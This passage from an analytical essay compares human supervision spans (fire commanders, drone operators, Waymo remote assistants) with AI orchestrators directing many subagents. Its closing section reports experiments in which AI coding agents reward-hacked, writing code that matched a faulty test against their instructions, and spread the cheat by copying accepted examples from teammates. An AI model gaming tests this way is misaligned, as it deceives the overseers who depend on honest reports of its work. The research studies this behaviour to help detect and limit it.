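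| Delay added | Calculation in minutes | Fan-out |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 / 1 + 1 | 5 |
| 20 seconds to regain awareness | 4 / 1.33 + 1 | 4 |
| 40 seconds in a queue | 4 / 2 + 1 | 3 |
| 2 minutes unnoticed | 4 / 4 + 1 | 2 |

The new formula is less precise than it appears. A robot waits in a queue while the operator works on another, so the wait uses up the robot's time, not the operator's. Cummings and Mitchell include the wait because the robot performs badly until someone helps, and they offer the result as an upper limit, not a forecast. Queues also grow with the number of robots, so waits measured with four robots are a poor guide to waits with ten.

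They measured the waits in an experiment with twelve people, most of them officers or officer trainees. Each supervised four simulated drones that were attacking air defenses. The drones followed planned routes by themselves, and the operator changed the plans when something unexpected happened. There were seven such events in one half-hour session and thirteen in the other. Some operators had only a table of times, others had a timeline, and others had a timeline with recommendations. In the most automated version, the drones armed and fired by themselves unless the operator vetoed the attack within 30 seconds.

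Waits averaged 35 seconds when drones were queued for the operator's attention and 264 seconds when the operator had not noticed a problem. The researchers counted a problem as unnoticed only if the operator was doing nothing else at the time, so operators were free to help during the longer waits.

Including the waits cut the predicted fan-out in the busier session by 36 to 67 percent, with the smallest drop in the version with the veto. The operators who received recommendations struggled because they kept trying to perfect the schedule and stopped paying attention to the drones. Only three people used each version, so individual ability may explain much of the difference between versions. There is better evidence that unnoticed problems matter, since they accounted for most of the waiting in both sessions.

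### One person and a hundred robots

Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023) conclude in *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* that one person can. Their evidence comes from OFFSET, a program run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. In the program's last field exercise, in November 2021, their team sent a swarm of small drones and ground robots into a mock town at Fort Campbell, an Army base, to search for simulated enemies. One person at a time usually commanded the swarm through a virtual reality headset. On the main days, the swarm had between 81 and 93 real vehicles, plus 30 to 125 simulated ones.

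The commander gave orders to groups, such as to survey a building. Software then picked suitable vehicles nearby, and the vehicles planned their own routes and flew back when their batteries ran low. Adams told DroneDJ that the commanders "weren't physically driving each individual vehicle". The opening plan the team had prepared for November 16 covered all 91 real vehicles with eight group orders, only one more than the top of the ICS range.

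*From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023), which describes another swarm system, explains that giving one order to a group of robots reduces the operator's interaction time per robot. If an order takes one minute to give and keeps a group working for the next four, one operator can keep five groups going. With twenty robots in each group, the operator can supervise 100 robots.

The saving from grouping disappears when robots need help individually. Suppose the operator has four groups of 25, which leaves one minute in every five for a robot that gets stuck. If freeing one takes a minute, the operator can help only one robot every five minutes, so each of the 100 robots would have to run for more than eight hours, on average, between problems. A fan-out of five is compatible with a swarm of 100 because fan-out usually counts robots that each need separate attention.

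The commanders in the exercise were rarely overloaded, by the researchers' measure. An algorithm estimated their workload every five seconds from sensor readings of their heart rate, breathing, posture and voice, and it classified 377 of 12,181 estimates, about 3 percent, as overload. But an eye tracker would not fit under the headset, so the researchers used an average from a model for the visual workload. Both commanders had also helped develop the system and used it for several hours a week. Other team members watched for safety hazards and changed the batteries.

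Overload came in bursts. On November 16, it made up 16 percent of the estimates while visitors were watching and the commander was trying to keep as many vehicles as possible in the air, and less than 5 percent after the visitors left. The commander still had to keep track of individual vehicles despite being able to give orders to groups. The longest burst, over three and a half minutes, came after the visitors had left, when the commander was working out how many vehicles were still active and which drones needed new batteries.

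The exercise is good evidence that one trained person can launch and redirect a swarm of this size. It does not show how many vehicles would be too many, because the researchers did not compare swarms of different sizes under the same conditions.

### What current ratios count

Drone units in Ukraine have a much lower ratio of drones to people in many of their attacks. A pilot who steers an attack drone by its video picture has to watch it for nearly the whole flight, so the neglect time is close to zero and the pilot can fly only one drone at a time. Often a colleague navigates or prepares the next drone, so the crew has fewer than one drone in the air per person.

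Remote assistants at Aurora, which runs driverless trucks, can give a truck information or advice but cannot drive it, according to Interiano (2026) in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*. If nobody answers a truck's request, the truck is supposed to make itself safe, for example by pulling off the freeway.

Waymo reported in *Advice not control the role of remote assistance* (2026) that in February 2026 it had about 70 assistants on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 driverless taxis, or about 43 cars per assistant. The assistants respond to requests from cars rather than each watching 43 of them. According to Waymo's letter to Senator Edward Markey, a car sends a request when it meets an ambiguous situation, and a qualified assistant who is free takes it. The assistant might suggest a path around an obstacle or check whether the car is clean. The exchange typically lasts seconds,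 after which the assistant can take a request from any other car. Most of the time, the car resolves the question before the answer arrives.

It is hard to judge the assistants' workload from the ratio without knowing how many requests they receive. None of the seven companies that replied to Markey disclosed how often its assistants intervene, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026). If each answer took 30 seconds and Waymo's assistants were busy half the time, they could answer 70 requests a minute, enough for each of the 3,000 cars to send one every 43 minutes.

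By late November 2026, Waymo's fleet had grown to 4,488 cars, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). With the same 70 assistants, that would be about 64 cars each, but Waymo said in its letter that staffing would change with the rate of requests.

Rules can also set the ratio. Human Progress reports that Chinese regulators long required about one remote operator for every three cars, partly because they worried about taxi drivers' jobs, and have since loosened the requirement. The old ratio is therefore weak evidence about how many cars one person could manage.

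People who run several coding agents at once have a job more like a manager's. They give each agent a task, answer its questions, approve commands that could do damage, and review the finished code. How often they intervene depends on how long the tasks are and what the agents may do without permission. If an agent works for 30 minutes and its code takes 10 minutes to review, one person can keep 30 / 10 + 1 = 4 agents busy.

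A better agent might work for three hours without help. If the review still took 10 minutes, fan-out would rise to 19. But if the agent wrote six times as much code and the review took an hour, fan-out would still be four. Greater autonomy raises fan-out only if the work of checking grows more slowly than the work the agent does. Automated tests can help, since a reviewer who trusts them can skip some of the code they cover.

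### When many machines need help at once

Machines that seldom need help leave their supervisor with long quiet periods. *Improving Human Performance Using Mixed Granularity of Control in Multi-Human Multi-Robot Interaction* (2019) describes the "out-of-the-loop" problem, in which operators who are not engaged in a task lose awareness of its state and perform worse when they have to step in. Many machines may then need help at once, because a situation that one machine cannot handle is often too difficult for the others as well.

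On December 20, 2025, a power cut turned off traffic lights across San Francisco. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the company's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. The cars could treat these as four-way stops, but some sent a request for confirmation first. The requests arrived in a spike, a backlog built up, and cars waiting for answers added to the congestion.

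Waymo later told a city hearing that the surge had also delayed answers on its hotline for emergency crews, according to San Francisco's county transportation authority (SFCTA). At least three Waymo cars got in the way of emergency services, delaying one ambulance by 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on their way to two fires.

The safety researcher Philip Koopman told Fortune (2025) that the cars' software did not seem to have failed. He called it an "operational management failure", because the company could not help so many cars at once, and said Waymo should have suspended the service earlier. Stanford CIS, a law and technology center, pointed out that some of the stopped cars were blocking one another, so an assistant might have to move one car before another could leave. The fan-out formula assumes that the machines are independent, but these cars no longer were. Dependence between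 machines had helped the operators in the maze experiment, but here it made more work.

A shared pool of assistants handles randomly timed requests well, because a busy hour in one city often coincides with a quiet one in another, but it handles a sudden surge much less well. At 30 seconds per answer, 70 assistants working without a pause can answer 140 requests a minute. If 800 cars in one city each sent a request every five minutes, the assistants would receive 160 requests a minute from that city alone.

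A fire commander also faces surges, but with far fewer subordinates. The table compares a commander of five crews with a supervisor of 40 machines, assuming each exchange takes 40 seconds, as in the radio example.

| | Fire commander | Supervisor of machines |
|---|---|---|
| Subordinates | 5 crews | 40 machines |
| Average time between calls from each | 5 minutes | 60 minutes |
| Share of time busy | 67% | 44% |
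| Time to answer everyone if all call at once | 3 min 20 s | 26 min 40 s |

A remote assistant's job is easier than an incident commander's in an average hour but much harder in an emergency. The commander has been following the fire, so he needs little time to understand a call, while the remote assistant may be seeing the street for the first time. A fire captain who cannot reach the commander will usually do something sensible or get help from the next crew. A car that stops and waits may be safe on an empty road, but not in front of a fire station.

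Planners who base the ratio on an ordinary day's requests will therefore set it too high for the worst day. They can keep spare assistants on call, or withdraw some of the machines when requests start to climb, as Koopman suggested. Either option reduces the savings from a high ratio.

### Approval without inspection

A supervisor who cannot keep up with requests can also clear them by approving everything. Suppose a programmer supervises ten coding agents, and every two minutes each agent asks for permission to run a command. A request then arrives every 12 seconds on average. If each request takes 30 seconds to understand, the programmer either leaves agents waiting or approves commands without reading them properly.

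The fan-out formula makes hasty approval look like an improvement. With two minutes between requests and 30 seconds to judge each one, fan-out is 120 / 30 + 1 = 5. If the programmer clicks "approve" after two seconds, it rises to 120 / 2 + 1 = 61. The agents keep working without waiting, but the programmer can miss a command that deletes something important. A measure of fan-out is only meaningful if it also counts the mistakes the supervisor fails to catch.

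A system that acts unless someone objects has a similar weakness. In the drone experiment, operators had 30 seconds to veto an attack, but they took about 80 seconds on average, across all four versions, to deal with one drone's problem. The veto period could therefore expire while the operator was busy with another drone, and this would look the same as a deliberate decision to allow the attack.

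A fire commander can also agree to a captain's request without thinking. But the captain has usually looked at the danger himself and has his own crew to protect, so the commander's approval is not the only check. A programmer may be the only person who looks at an agent's command before it runs. The programmer could let agents run harmless commands without permission, or confine the agents to a copy of the files where mistakes do little damage. The programmer would then have fewer requests to review and more time to read each one.

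## Which reasons for a small span depend on human subordinates

A programmer with too many coding agents to watch can put another agent, called an orchestrator, in charge of them. The orchestrator splits a task, assigns the parts to other agents (often called subagents) and combines their results. In an "agent swarm", as *SwarmBench* (2026) defines it, the orchestrator creates its subagents during the task, so nobody fixes its span in advance.

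Armies and fire services have kept spans small for many reasons, and the table shows which of those reasons depend on the subordinates being human.

| Reason for a small span | AI subordinates, human leader | AI subordinates, AI leader |
|---|---|---|
| Courage and morale | Mostly disappears | Mostly disappears |
| Fatigue | Remains for the leader only | Disappears, but long tasks cause other problems |
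| Training and discipline | Changes form | Changes form |
| Accounting for lives | Remains only if agents can endanger people | Same |
| The leader's attention | Remains | A limit on text replaces it |
| Channel capacity | Remains over radio | Remains over radio |
| Conflict between tasks | Remains | Remains |
| Checking the work | Remains unless software can do it | Same |

### Reasons that concern the subordinates themselves

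An agent is in no danger, so it doesn't need the nearby leader that S. L. A. Marshall wanted for frightened soldiers. Agents do sometimes get a kind of encouragement, but software can send it. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes an Anthropic experiment in which one lead agent had 999 helpers. During the run, the software sent the lead 19 reminders of the time remaining, each encouraging it to keep going. A program could send the same reminder to all thousand agents, while a sergeant can encourage only the soldiers who can hear him.

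Agents also don't sleep, so an orchestrator doesn't need a second shift the way leaders at a long fire do. However, *The New Science of Managing Agents* (Lattimer, Chong and colleagues, 2026) notes that agents work reliably only on shorter tasks than people can manage. A fresh agent can take over from its predecessor's notes, but anything missing from the notes is lost. A human leader of agents still gets tired.

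Training still matters with subagents, but in a different way. Subagents that run on the same model have the same abilities and respond to orders in much the same way, which armies spend years trying to achieve through drill. One briefing can therefore serve them all. But Lattimer and colleagues point out that agents built on similar models tend to make the same mistakes, tend to agree with what they are told even when it is wrong, and often fail to carry lessons from one task to the next. If ten such agents report that a plan is sound, the leader has learned less than he would from ten people. A fire captain who found a road blocked yesterday will avoid it today, but an agent may need to be told again that it is blocked.

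The quality of subordinates still matters. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) mixed stronger and weaker models in teams that searched the web. In all three model families tested, teams with strong subagents and a weaker orchestrator did better than teams with a strong orchestrator and weaker subagents. This resembles the old advice that experienced subordinates need less supervision, although the experiment did not test whether a leader could direct more of them. The leader must also meet a minimum standard. In one test in *SwarmResearch* (2026), the orchestrator's only decision was which earlier solution a subagent should extend, and the model MiniMax-M2.5 struggled even with that.

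A fire commander has to know where every crew is because people may die if he forgets one. An orchestrator can abandon a subagent that fails and start another, but if the agents control vehicles or weapons, it has to know who is near each machine. Even with coding agents, an orchestrator that orders a stop has to confirm that every agent has stopped, because a forgotten one might go on changing files.

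### Reasons that concern the work

Unlike people who share a radio channel, agents in a data center exchange text over a network that can carry thousands of messages at once, so channel capacity hardly limits them. Other equipment can still limit them. Martin reports that a single shared machine could support only about 100 agents. More than half of the 100-agent runs ran out of memory, disk space or processing power and had to be stopped or restarted, until the researchers gave each agent its own small virtual machine. Communication limits are harder to remove for drones that coordinate by radio, because an enemy can jam their signals whether a person or a program leads them.

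Tasks can conflict no matter who does them. Two agents that edit the same file can ruin each other's changes, much as one fire crew's work can endanger another crew. Ten agents make 45 pairs that might interfere with each other, and a thousand make 499,500. Software can prevent some of these conflicts. In Martin's experiment, each agent worked on its own copy of the files, then asked to merge its finished work into a shared version. That stops agents from overwriting one another as they work, but they can still duplicate effort or write parts that don't fit together.

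The leader also has to check whether the work is any good, rather than rely on an agent's confident report. *Monitoring Teams of AI Agents* (Ray, 2025) analyzes monitoring a team as an economic problem and extends the analysis to teams with an AI supervisor. In that model, pairing the best supervisors with the best workers is efficient. The result is theoretical, but it is a reminder that an AI put in charge of a team still has to check the team's work.

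### What replaces attention in an orchestrator

An orchestrator does not get distracted by forty captains calling at once, but it can take only a limited amount of text into account. This limit is its context window, which developers measure in tokens, pieces of text that average about three quarters of an English word. If an orchestrator keeps every report in full, then

agents × rounds of reports × tokens per report ≤ usable tokens

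Suppose an orchestrator has 200,000 usable tokens left after its instructions and plans, and each report takes 5,000. It can hold 40 reports, which could come from 40 agents that each report once or 4 agents that each report ten times. The table shows the effect of a larger window or shorter reports.

| Usable tokens | Tokens per report | Reports it can hold | Agents over 10 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
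| 200,000 | 5,000 | 40 | 4 |
| 1,000,000 | 5,000 | 200 | 20 |
| 200,000 | 500 | 400 | 40 |
| 1,000,000 | 500 | 2,000 | 200 |

Both context window sizes are realistic. A tutorial by Noqta lists 200,000 tokens for Claude Sonnet 5 and a million for Claude Fable 5, although instructions and plans take up part of each.

In the queueing model, a fire commander can catch up when calls slow down, but an orchestrator's window keeps filling, however slowly reports arrive, until something removes or shortens them. A span that works for an hour may therefore be too wide for a week. The orchestrator may also perform worse well before the window is full ("context rot"), so 40 reports is an upper limit.

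The usual remedy is to summarize. Cutting each report from 5,000 tokens to 500 lets the same orchestrator follow ten times as many agents, but it discards nine tenths of the text. Whoever writes the summary decides what the leader will know, as a general's staff does. Adding a level increases the loss. If 40 lower orchestrators each condense 40 reports into one 5,000-token report, the top orchestrator can cover 1,600 reports, but only about 125 tokens, or roughly 90 words, remain from each.

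An orchestrator can also keep material outside its context window and look it up later. According to *Anthropic Context Engineering*, the lead agent in Anthropic's research system saves its plan to external storage at the start, because the system cuts off text beyond 200,000 tokens. An orchestrator can store full reports the same way, but if a summary omits a problem, it won't give the orchestrator a reason to check the full report for it.

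Unlike a general, an orchestrator can be copied, and two copies could each read half the reports. The copies would start with the same plan, but after reading different reports they might give contradictory orders. Someone would have to settle the differences, which would bring back a level of command.

*Managing the Machine*, by Tambe, Gao and colleagues, quotes advice to developers from LangGraph, a toolkit for building AI agents, that as a system grows "the complexity can overwhelm a single supervisor". LangGraph recommends forming specialized teams in a hierarchy, much as the ICS manuals do.

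### What the experiments varied

In June 2025, Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* reported that an orchestrator with subagents outperformed a single agent by 90.2 percent on internal research tests. The subagents searched for different things at the same time and sent condensed findings to the orchestrator. The teams used far more tokens than the single agent, and on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts on the web, the number of tokens used explained 80 percent of the variation in performance. Much of the benefit may have come from doing more work rather than organizing it better.

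Kim and colleagues separated the two by giving single agents and teams the same total computing budget. They ran 260 combinations of model, task and organization, using nine models and six sets of tasks. Some teams had an orchestrator, some worked as peers, some combined the two arrangements, and in others the agents worked alone and a program joined their answers.

With the budget fixed, adding an orchestrator and subagents raised performance by only 0.2 percent on a web-browsing test but by 80.8 percent on financial analysis. In the financial analysis, one subagent could study regulation and news, another company filings and a third operations, before the orchestrator combined their findings. On planning tasks from the game Minecraft, the same arrangement cut performance by about half. A single agent could look up a recipe, move the materials and craft the object in three steps. A team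 gave one agent the recipe and another the inventory, although neither job needed its own agent, and used much of its budget on messages.

This supports the view that dependencies between tasks limit teams of agents as they do teams of people. When each step depends on the last, extra subordinates can do little in parallel, but the leader still has to coordinate them.

The same study is known for finding that errors grew 17.2 times among agents working independently but only 4.4 times under an orchestrator. These figures estimate the extra work that coordination failures caused, not the increase in wrong answers. Averaged over all the tasks, independent agents succeeded 37.0 percent of the time, orchestrated teams 46.3 percent, and single agents 46.6 percent. An orchestrator therefore prevented much of the harm from splitting up the work, but on average the team did no better than one agent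 with the whole budget. The models dated from 2025, so a single agent today could probably do more of these tasks.

Kim and colleagues also tried teams of three, five, seven and nine agents. Gemini 2.0 Flash did best with seven. With the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro, an orchestrated team gained less and less from each agent beyond five. These numbers resemble the ICS range, but the total budget was fixed, so each agent in a team of nine had a much smaller share than each agent in a team of three. The larger teams might have done worse for that reason, even if the orchestrator had no trouble directing them.

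A later study, *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (Wu, Liang and Hu, 2026), measured token use as teams of 1 to 32 agents built eight web applications. Tokens per agent fell until the team had about eight members, then rose. This finding doesn't measure the quality of the work, and the figure of eight covers the whole team rather than one leader's direct reports.

The figure of eight may also say little about coordination alone. Suppose planning a project costs *F* tokens whatever the size of the team, each agent's own work costs *c*, and communication costs *d* times the square of the number of agents *n*. The cost per agent is then

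*F* / *n* + *c* + *dn*

which is lowest when *n* = √(*F* / *d*). If *F* is 64 times *d*, the best size is eight. If planning costs four times as much, the best size rises to 16, although communication is no easier than before.

Moonshot, a Chinese AI company, has gone much further. Its Kimi K2.5 model can direct up to 100 subagents through 1,500 steps, and K2.6 up to 300 through 4,000, according to *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026). Moonshot trained K2.5 to direct subagents using reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results. K2.5 can also choose to create another subagent. At these limits, subagents average 15 steps each for K2.5 and about 13 for K2.6. A leader can have many subordinates if each does a short job and reports back once. However, the figures are the company's maximums and do not show that 300 subagents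 do better than 30.

Lattimer and colleagues came closer to isolating the effect of organization by arranging the same ten agents either as one group or as separate teams. The better arrangement depended on the task and gained up to 13 percentage points. But they did not vary the number of agents under one leader.

None of these studies varied span alone. To do that, researchers could give 64 subagents identical jobs and budgets, put them under one orchestrator in some runs and split them among eight in others, and set the same total token limit for leadership in every run. This would be much easier than the equivalent test with an army, because researchers could reset every agent and rerun the task.

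### The case for large flat teams

The best evidence for a very wide span is the experiment with 999 helpers. They had to prove Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step. Dozens of agents and a researcher had taken 11 days to write the first complete Lean proof, which Anthropic published in September 2026. The team of 1,000 finished in 28.7 hours, used a third as many output tokens, and wrote a proof one seventh as long.

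Martin explains that the researchers gave the team 60 statements to prove, including the final theorem, and told the lead to divide the work among the helpers. The helpers claimed tasks, left notes and recorded finished work in a shared database. Nobody steered the team during the run.

A span of 999 is far larger than any in this history of armies and fire services, and the team completed an extremely difficult task. This is strong evidence that a large organization of agents does not always need layers of middle managers designed by people, but weaker evidence that one leader can closely direct 999 subordinates. If the lead had divided its time equally among them over the whole run, each would have received about 103 seconds. Much of the coordination happened through the database, which worked rather like a staging area manager's records at a fire.

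Other software took over much of the supervision. Lean rejected any proof with a faulty step, so the lead did not have to read each proof to check it. A fire commander has no similar program to check whether a roof is safe. A classifier also examined every command and file edit before it ran, and a separate monitor reviewed all the team's actions.

The comparison with September does not show that the flat structure made the team faster, because the new team also had a newer model, many more agents, and 47 smaller results already proved in the earlier project. The earlier team had also relied on a shared record, a platform called Prove2Me, which linked each statement to the smaller statements it needed so that an agent could find a piece ready to work on. According to DAPLab's *Prove2Me* (2026), attempts without a shared record failed because agents lost track of which results depended on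 which and duplicated work. Agents using the platform eventually proved 29,500 intermediate theorems.

Even Lean can confirm only that a proof establishes a statement, not that the statement means what its author intended. Anthropic explains in its technical report that agents in the September project wrote the intermediate statements and checked one another's. In the later experiment, the researchers supplied the 60 main statements and their definitions, which removed some of the hardest checking before the lead began.

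Most work has no equivalent of Lean. Tests can catch many faults in a program, but they may miss a security flaw or a feature that nobody wanted, and no program can fully check a policy report. *Self-Organizing Agent Teams Learn to Reason Together* (Zou, 2026) found that the ability to recognize correct work matters even among agents that organize themselves. Across eight sets of problems, teams gained the most over their strongest member when they could tell good reasoning from bad once it appeared. The rank correlation was 0.90, where 1 is a perfect match. Eight sets are not many, but the result fits the Fermat experiment.

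A flat team with one leader also differs from a team with none. *Scale Agents with Planners and Workers for Week-Long Coding* describes 20 coding agents that worked without a hierarchy and achieved only as much as two or three would have. They waited for one another to release shared files, and after the developers fixed that, they avoided hard tasks and made small, safe changes. The developers then had some agents plan and others carry out the plans. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) similarly reports that agents work together well when one can call on another like a tool, with a clear request and a clear result, but struggle when they have to deal with each other as equals over time.

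Cursor, a programming software company, also uses a tree of agents, in which planners split a goal into pieces and workers carry them out. When Cursor had its new swarm rebuild the database program SQLite, the swarm reached 80 percent in four hours. An older version did so badly that Cursor paused it within two hours. The tree may have helped, but the new swarm may also differ from the old one in many ways besides its spans.

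People may not need to work out the right structure themselves. In *The Dot and the Swarm*, Mollick (2026) writes that he had expected managers to design teams of agents much as they design companies, but now thinks he was wrong because models can learn to organize the work themselves. Moonshot's trained orchestrator is an example. If Mollick is right, a fixed rule such as three to seven subordinates will be of little use to an orchestrator that can add a subagent whenever a task divides easily. The orchestrator would still have to learn to manage the problems that such rules try to control.

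### Influence outside the chain of command

A leader who checks every piece of work can still lose control if subordinates learn bad habits from one another. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied this in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. The agents had to solve programming problems, but one of the tests on their code was faulty, so correct code failed it. An agent could honestly submit the correct code anyway or report the fault, or it could cheat by writing code that gave the answer the faulty test expected, which its instructions forbade.

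Only 7 percent of agents cheated when they worked alone. In teams with a shared record of everyone's submissions, 94 percent of those who saw that a teammate's cheat had been accepted also cheated, though no leader had told them to.

Rejecting a cheat did not stop other agents from cheating. In one experiment, an AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents who saw them also cheated. That 34 percent rate is hard to interpret on its own, because 33 percent of agents in another experiment cheated before they saw any teammate's work. More convincing evidence is that 96 percent of agents copied a cheat when the record showed it had been accepted, and 68 percent still copied it when Vaid added a line saying that an audit had reversed the decision. Many agents probably used the cheat because they learned from it how to pass the test, whether or not the reviewer approved it.

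Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent could see the work of six neighbors. One agent in each network cheated in every round. Among the others, 44 percent of those with a cheating neighbor cheated, compared with 2 percent of the rest. When honest agents posted warnings about the faulty test, 12 percent of agents were cheating after three rounds, compared with 30 percent when the honest agents stayed silent.

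The effect is not universal. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test all 84 times it saw an accepted cheat. But Vaid cites another study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5, so the differences between models may depend on the setting. Vaid's experiments used only programming problems with a faulty test. In the networks, every agent followed the rule on a second problem.

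Agreement can spread among agents, just as cheating can. *1,000 AI Agents Started Agreeing Without Anyone Telling Them To* (Öz, 2026) describes agents that had to choose between two meaningless options and came to agree without being instructed or rewarded to do so. Such agreement may be harmless, or even useful, but it means that a leader cannot treat each agent's report as an independent opinion.

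Soldiers and firefighters also influence one another, and their leaders cannot erase what they have seen, but a leader of agents partly can. In one of Vaid's experiments, agents that had seen an accepted cheat and then moved to a new problem cheated 70 percent of the time. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rate was 39 percent, close to the 32 percent among agents whose first problem had come with an empty record. A leader could therefore replace agents between tasks and keep rejected cheats out of the shared record so that other agents don't see them.

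Reducing the number of agents under each orchestrator would not have the same effect if all the agents still read one record. An orchestrator with five subagents has a small span, but those five may be learning from 250 others through that record.
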